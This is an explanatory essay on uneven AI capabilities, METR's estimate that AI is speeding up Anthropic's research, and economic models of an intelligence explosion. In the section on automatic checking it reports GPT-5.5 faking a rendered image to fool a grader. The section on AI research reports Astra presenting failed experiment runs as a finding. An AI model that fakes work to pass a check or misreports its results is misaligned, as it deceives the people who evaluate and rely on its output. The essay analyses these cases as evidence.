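The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to write instructions for it.

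Some of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing marketing copy. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated over 40% better than those without it. A second group had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the interviews that contradicted what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

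Both assignments were ordinary work for a consultant, and people could not tell from the second that GPT-4 would mislead them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of AI's abilities jagged because AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to people. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the experiment's numbers don't measure what AI can do now. The experiment matters because it showed that people could not predict AI's failures from how hard a task is for a person.

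### Long projects and work that is hard to check

The same problem appears in longer work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Half of its 240 projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs, which runs the index with the Center for AI Safety. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good.

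The next table sets these scores beside the same models' results on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 62.7% |

Astra scored about three times as high as Fable 5 on the games but only five points higher on the freelance work. A model's rank can also depend on the measure, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the freelance work, slightly higher than Astra.

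The Center for AI Safety found in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that a time horizon could not summarise the freelance results, because models' success did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. METR's forecasts that AI will complete ever longer tasks therefore cannot simply carry over from programming to other remote work.

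But the weak results are improving fast. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The ratio of successes to failures thus rose about 27-fold in just over a year, and another such increase would bring the score to about 95%. This extrapolation is crude, because the testers have also given agents better tools and larger budgets, and the remaining projects may be much harder than those agents have already completed. Even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike most jobs.

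Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that need judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, although it had seen many examples. Hong and colleagues stress that meeting 65% of the requirements still means failing the task, since a manager would have sent back every one of these pieces. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt.

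### Learning on the job and physical tasks

The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) emphasises that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps what it learns during a task only while that information remains in the text it can see. ARC-AGI-3 tests short-term learning by putting a player in a game without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends partly on how few moves the player needs. Chollet (2026), who created the ARC-AGI tests, found that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

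Astra changed that within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which the model has to decide what to write down and carry forward. The score rose to 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that software, Astra needed fewer moves than a typical human player on 96% of levels. Much of its remaining weakness in the standard set-up was therefore in keeping track of what it had already worked out.

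This is strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot learn anything new after training. It is weaker evidence about learning a job, because each game is short, with fixed rules and a definite end, while an employee builds up knowledge of clients, colleagues and past mistakes over months. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

AI's physical skill still lags, though it has improved in simulation. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, compared with 29.8% for Astra. Hinchcliffe warns that skill in a simulator is not the same as a fleet of working robots. Real objects slip, bend and break in ways that a simulator reproduces imperfectly, and physical robots cannot practise as quickly as simulated ones.

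Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), published in July, counts household chores among the "durable human advantages", which still seems right. But its list also includes ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released the same month, scores over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. In February the mathematician Lauren Williams said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was not so good at "making a creative leap", but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later.

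Some researchers doubt that progress is especially uneven. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers for over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They found that AI mostly improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that many capabilities are increasingly improving together.

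*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* covers only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, so it excludes many of AI's known weaknesses. Within those limits, its result undermines the second premise, that abilities improve at different rates. But it also supports Marcus's conclusion, because a broad and gradual rise has no sudden moment either.

### Is automatic checking the cause?

Progress may be uneven because reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the attempts. Mathematics is the best example. OpenAI's first solution to a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, came exactly six months before the Riemann proof. Epoch AI's results fit this pattern, with AI further along on clearly defined work than on open-ended work.

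Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, about 20 times as much as Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize team credited better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could also have trained the model on similar puzzles, since the test's format was already public when Opus 5 was developed. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results support the training explanation but don't prove it, because Ning cannot tell what data Anthropic used.

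The Remote Labor Index is harder to explain this way. No program can determine whether a client would accept an animation, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Developers may have found substitutes for a perfect check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. A rough ranking may be enough for training, because the developer mainly needs to know which of two attempts is better.

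But a model can fool such a judge. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of the finished bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges often cannot operate the software well enough to do so. Training on their verdicts could therefore teach models to fake results more convincingly.

Music transcription is another case the theory doesn't explain well. A developer could generate recordings from known scores and have a program check every note, but models still failed at transcription in the Center for AI Safety's tests. The cause may be poor audio processing, or companies may simply not have tried to train this skill. Automatic checking explains AI's strengths better than its weaknesses, because developers also choose which skills to pursue, and models still struggle to operate many ordinary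 programs.

### Whether skill at AI research would be enough

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still expect runaway progress. An AI that was superhuman at AI research could work out why it was bad at something else, create practice tasks, train a new version and repeat this until the weakness was gone. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects something like this. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he takes the Riemann proof to mean that models will be intelligent enough to "automate all of AI research". He argues that in other fields, models now mostly lack specific knowledge and context rather than raw intelligence.

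Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making AI better at making AI. If so, the reliance on automatic checking that keeps AI uneven would also favour the skill that matters most for a singularity.

Parts of AI development do fit his description. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a chip. Kernels are simple to test because a program can compare their output with the correct result and measure their speed. A faster kernel lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) therefore treats KernelBench-Mega, a benchmark of kernel writing, as a meaningful signal of how well AI can build itself.

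GPT-5.6 also showed that a model can contribute to AI development despite glaring weaknesses. OpenAI said that the largest version, Sol, had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller one, Luna, by itself. Yet Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where people reliably score above 90%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Astra then removed most of that weakness. This supports the reply to Marcus, because Sol could train another model even though it was poor at simple games, and developers could fix the defect quickly once they had a clear test for it.

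But the repair depended on the test. Chollet had spent a long time working out what AI lacked, and people had designed the games and tried them on about 500 members of the public. An automated researcher would have to do the same work for weaknesses that nobody had yet described. Wang and Yudkowsky also draw large conclusions from mathematics, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

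AI research also includes steps that are hard to check, and not all of them call for research taste. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra missed this set-up mistake and reported the failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities.

An automatic check might not have caught this, since the code ran and produced a result. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly would appear to score about 55% if 22% of its answers were missing. An automated laboratory that relied on that score might abandon a good idea and base its next experiments on a false result.

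However, an AI company can test many conclusions by training another model and measuring whether it performs better. Mistakes waste time and chips, but they don't mislead researchers permanently. This makes AI research easier to automate than screenwriting but harder than mathematics. The objection is therefore much stronger against rapid progress in every field than against rapid progress in programming, mathematics and other skills with good tests.

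Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, told eWeek in January 2026 that a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI with "a lot more practical, real-world skills" (*How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*). This objection applies to the part of the scenario in which AI takes control of institutions, but less to an intelligence explosion that begins as software inside one company.

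The repair process would be slowest for skills where the AI cannot recognise good work. To improve a successor's graphic design, for example, an automated researcher needs some way to tell a clear chart from a cluttered one, and Fable 5.1 could not do this reliably even when given examples. Human reviewers could judge the work instead, as they do for the Remote Labor Index, but progress on those skills would then depend on how fast people can work.

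## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies already use their models for much of their own research, so the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion exists in some form. Its strength is what matters for 2027, but outsiders can rarely judge it because the relevant records are private. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

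METR mainly estimated the pace of progress, meaning how quickly Anthropic's models improve compared with an earlier period. Labour uplift, the gain in individual researchers' productivity, is usually much larger.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free tokens for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, merged code and spending on AI agents, as well as surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, according to a METR passage quoted in Zvi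 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also received scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It called the three newest Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it, so people who follow only product launches notice a change in the trend late. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores.

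The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At this rate, the ratio of points earned to points missed on a benchmark doubles in about half the time it used to.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on choices such as how to model the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and Brinsa reports that most of these fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

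METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of the next table applies that share to each estimate, on a logarithmic scale. METR made this guess only for its overall judgement, so the figures in the other rows are illustrative.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | AI's part at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
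| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | 1.7 (1.2 or 2.4) |

The overall judgement also draws on interviews and on evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

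### Whether the trend really steepened

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed another reading of the scores. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds 5 points once. The index gains 15 points that year and seems to be rising 1.5 times as fast, although research is no quicker than before and the next year's gain will again be 10. The Mythos jump was certainly big. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. After allowing for a jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

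If Ord were right, later models should have returned to the old slope. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models instead made a lasting change look more plausible. METR explained that including these models also made its estimate of the acceleration higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported when it released its model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the newer models cover only a few months, too short a period to rule out Ord's reading. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris instead replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

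Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, as METR acknowledges, which would make a return to its normal rate look like an acceleration. METR's baseline period starts six months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve much faster than others, so if Anthropic was late to adopt reasoning, some of its recent gains would come from catching up.

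Catching up would also explain why the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may instead have tuned its models less to benchmarks than its rivals did. In that case, the rivals' scores would exaggerate their earlier progress, and comparing Anthropic with its own past would be fairer. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right. It supports some acceleration at Anthropic more strongly than it supports a doubling, and it provides much less information about whether the whole industry has sped up.

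AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. But it can understate improvement too, because benchmarks close to their maximum score have little room to show it. METR observes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

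METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than before, but its use was already growing rapidly, and the baseline includes that earlier growth. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the faster trend. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025 but had become less important than AI by October 2026.

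One reason to suspect AI is that the trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR itself thinks other causes mattered a great deal at that point, which weakens this evidence. If they did, and if the trend has stayed about equally steep since, their effect must have faded as AI's grew. The case for 80% therefore depends on what happened inside the company during 2026, and most of the evidence about that is secret.

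Some of the interviewees described how AI helps. One researcher said promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Another told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program. But another interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

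At the time of the assessment, AI was mostly assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. At the beginning of 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, according to company figures reported by Rodriguez. People still supervised that work, and it may not have accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's progress, because routine experiments are probably easier to hand over than decisions about the next large training run.

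The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Even the table's value for all developers, 1.3, is at the top of that range. How much the 1.7 figure should change forecasts for 2027 and whether the effect will compound are separate questions.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that some relied on redacted material. Its researchers say much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to depend on their judgement far more than would be ideal.

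Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Someone who trusts METR's judgement should therefore give a doubling more weight than the published scores alone would justify. METR has reasons to protect its reputation, but it is not completely independent of Anthropic. It notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

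Anthropic also abandoned METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. This matters more for judging Anthropic's safety promises than for estimating the pace of progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply in full. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable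 argument for hiding methods, but a less convincing one for hiding summary figures, such as how much of the acceleration each stage of training accounts for, because a rival could learn little from them about how to copy it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. One threshold in that policy requires the pace of progress to double relative both to what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and to its fastest sustained progress without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

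In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa quotes the private report, in which Anthropic conceded that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

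This history counts against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated its progress to attract investors before its stock market listing. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Companies can have reasons to overstate progress, since it may please investors, and to understate it, since crossing a safety threshold creates obligations.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns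 the company's direction.

Relying on expectations makes sense for a safety policy, since faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after the research is done. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can learn little from the announcement about how fast progress is now. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or publish the forecasts. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and the company had not yet published the fuller analysis it had promised.

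### Why staff can report 12-fold gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the pace of progress might only have doubled.

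Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the research process by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part takes f/s. The overall speed-up is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 45% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest does not change, the work as a whole goes 1/(0.55 + 0.45/12) = 1.7 times as fast. The 45% is illustrative, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share. The unchanged 55% would include waiting for training runs, discussing results and deciding what to try next.

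| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6-fold | 12-fold | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

If AI helps with 45% of the work, doubling the gain on that work from 6-fold to 12-fold raises the overall speedup only from 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above about 1.8-fold. Extending AI's help to more of the work makes a much bigger difference. Evidence that AI had begun to choose experiments or interpret results would therefore be a much stronger sign of faster research than a further rise in the poll figure alone.

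People may also count work that they would not otherwise have done. Someone who used to try one idea a day and now tries twelve can fairly report a 12-fold gain, but they presumably used to try the one they thought best. If the other eleven are less promising, the value of their work rises less than 12-fold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning of uplift, in response to an earlier figure from Anthropic. AI gives a fourfold uplift if the company would be equally happy to keep it or to lose all AI help and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. The question in the Slack polls was less demanding, so forecasters cannot put a reply of 12 directly into a model that needs this kind of uplift.

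### Counting code

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in earlier years. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified programming tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In a recurring test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

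The last result shows real skill at a task that AI companies care about, but AI is strongest at tasks like this one, where a program can measure the result exactly, in this case the running time. A 52-fold gain on one piece of code also does not make a whole training run 52 times as fast. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

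Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the figure implies a substantial uplift. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models all imply an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The assumption that the new code is as good and as concise is doubtful, because an agent can produce long code with almost no effort from the person who asked for it.

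A reader commenting on Kwa's post pointed out that the effect of faster coding on research depends on how code and other work combine. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time, then a researcher whose code suddenly took no time to write could do twice as much of the other work. That would require only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase in code would involve waste. Either researchers now use much more code for each result, or their other work has also become faster. The first seems likely if staff are trying many more ideas, and it would mean that research has sped up by much less than eightfold.

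### What controlled trials found

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a METR trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers estimated how long each task would take before learning whether they could use AI for it, which let METR adjust for difficulty. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% more productive, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*.

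The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it remains good evidence that people misjudge their own speed. The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported figure of 12 would fall to about 8. That could explain only a small part of the gap between 12 and 2. Most of the gap would have to come from work that AI does not speed up and from extra work of lower value.

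METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) described the results as an unreliable signal because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

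The missing tasks were the ones on which AI would have helped most. If AI cuts nine tasks from 10 hours each to 9, and another task from 20 hours to 2, the total falls from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%. Participants also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but cannot tell by how much.

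Wide use of AI has therefore made controlled trials harder to run just when their results would be most useful. METR could allow or forbid AI by developer rather than by task, but then the keenest AI users might refuse to join. The developers in both trials worked on open-source projects, so even a perfect measurement of their speedup would not show how much faster AI helps a company train better models.

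### What surveys can add

In a METR survey from May 2026, participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4-fold to 2-fold and their speed by 3-fold. This gap would be expected if AI speeds up some tasks much more than others and leads people to do extra work of lower value. Participants also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. METR's first trial found that AI was slowing people down at that time, though it studied different people doing a particular kind of work. This suggests that the survey answers are better for comparing one year with the next than for measuring the size of the gain.

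In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of this kind to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence that the model could not automate research in important fields. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research considerably long before automating it completely. By October, METR believed this was happening at Anthropic.

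### OpenAI and Google

No outside group has published an equally detailed assessment of another leading company. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). These expectations about full automation don't show how fast research is going now.

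OpenAI has published more data than Anthropic about how its staff use AI, so Naam relies mainly on OpenAI and Google to compare benchmarks with real work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models. This comes closer to Redwood Research's strict definition than an emoji poll does, because the researchers must weigh AI against something else of value. Tadepalli's much lower uplift of 1.3 over an older model comes from their answers.

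OpenAI's pace of progress also seems to have changed less, since its internal capability index has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so its earlier progress may already have included a gain that reached Anthropic later. This comparison makes an industry-wide doubling less likely but does not rule out one at Anthropic.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that AI generates half of Google's new code. Without a measure of how fast Google's models improved before and after, that figure cannot show how much time AI has saved. Naam's records of internal use suggest that Google's agents still need close supervision on all but very short research tasks. But a researcher who hands over dozens of these short tasks a day could save hours, even if no agent could run the project alone.

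## Whether the feedback loop accelerates or runs into bottlenecks

METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026, but forecasts for 2027 depend on whether the extra speed compounds. If AI makes research twice as fast and its help then stays the same, progress continues at a faster but constant rate. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough for the next one to arrive sooner.

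*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an older example of such a loop, in which better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. That loop never led to runaway progress in the chip industry, so the existence of a loop does little to prove that AI progress will accelerate. The loop's gains also have to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

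### The equation behind the estimates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, as do most researchers who study the loop. Let A be the quality of a company's software, measured by how much it can do with a given number of chips, and let R be the company's research effort. Then

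dA/dt = k · A^(1−b) · R^l

where k is a constant. The number b expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The number l expresses how much faster progress becomes when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With l = 0.5, for example, four times as much effort makes progress twice as fast.

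While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(l−b). Progress accelerates if l is larger than b, that is, if r = l/b exceeds 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency one and a half times, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is below 1, each round of improvement provides less research effort than the next one needs, and growth slows.

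An r slightly above 1 would not bring a singularity within a year. The growth follows the formula for reaching infinity at a finite date, with ε = l − b = b(r − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(−b(r−1)) times as long as the one before. The table assumes a first doubling time of 4 months and a b of 0.5. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either in a fully automated laboratory.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth of software efficiency in a year | Time until all the doublings have happened |
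|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 121% | 5.9-fold | Never |
| 1 | 100% | 8-fold | Never |
| 1.07 | 98% | 8.4-fold | 167 months |
| 1.2 | 93% | 9.4-fold | 60 months |
| 2 | 71% | 68-fold | 14 months |
| 2.52 | 59% | Infinite | 10 months |

With r = 1.2, the formula takes five years to reach infinity, and after one year the loop barely differs from an ordinary exponential. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points whenever its training compute grows 2.7-fold. If better software counts in the same way as more compute, the exponential's 8-fold gain adds 13.5 points and the loop's 9.4-fold gain adds 14.6. No current measurement could reliably detect a difference of one point. With r = 2, the gain would be about 27 points, which would be easy to detect.

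The speed also depends on b. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, a loop with r = 2 would take 25 months rather than 14. A forecaster can therefore use an estimate of r alone to judge whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon the acceleration would matter.

Even if the feedback loop slows down, software could make nearly two years' worth of normal progress in 2027. Suppose software normally improves threefold a year, and a company then hands its research to AI systems that do ten times as much. With b = 0.5 and r = 0.7, the growth rate jumps to 2.2 times its old value and then begins to fall. Software still improves about eightfold in the first year, compared with ninefold over two years at the old rate.

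### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled each year, because the staff of leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Researchers disagree much more about how fast software efficiency has grown. The next table applies the formula to the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

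| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 |

These estimates range from a loop that soon fizzles out to one that reaches infinity in about a year. Better data would help, but companies have released little information about training compute since 2024.

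*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), by two researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the best-known case that the loop could run away. It starts from AI that can do all AI research and concludes from past improvements in algorithms that such AI could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. According to Lifland and colleagues, Davidson's toy model from November 2026 gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software alone can sustain the loop. With the illustrative inputs above, reaching superintelligence that quickly would require an r of around 2. The toy model therefore estimates how quickly a runaway loop would move, but provides no evidence that the loop will run away.

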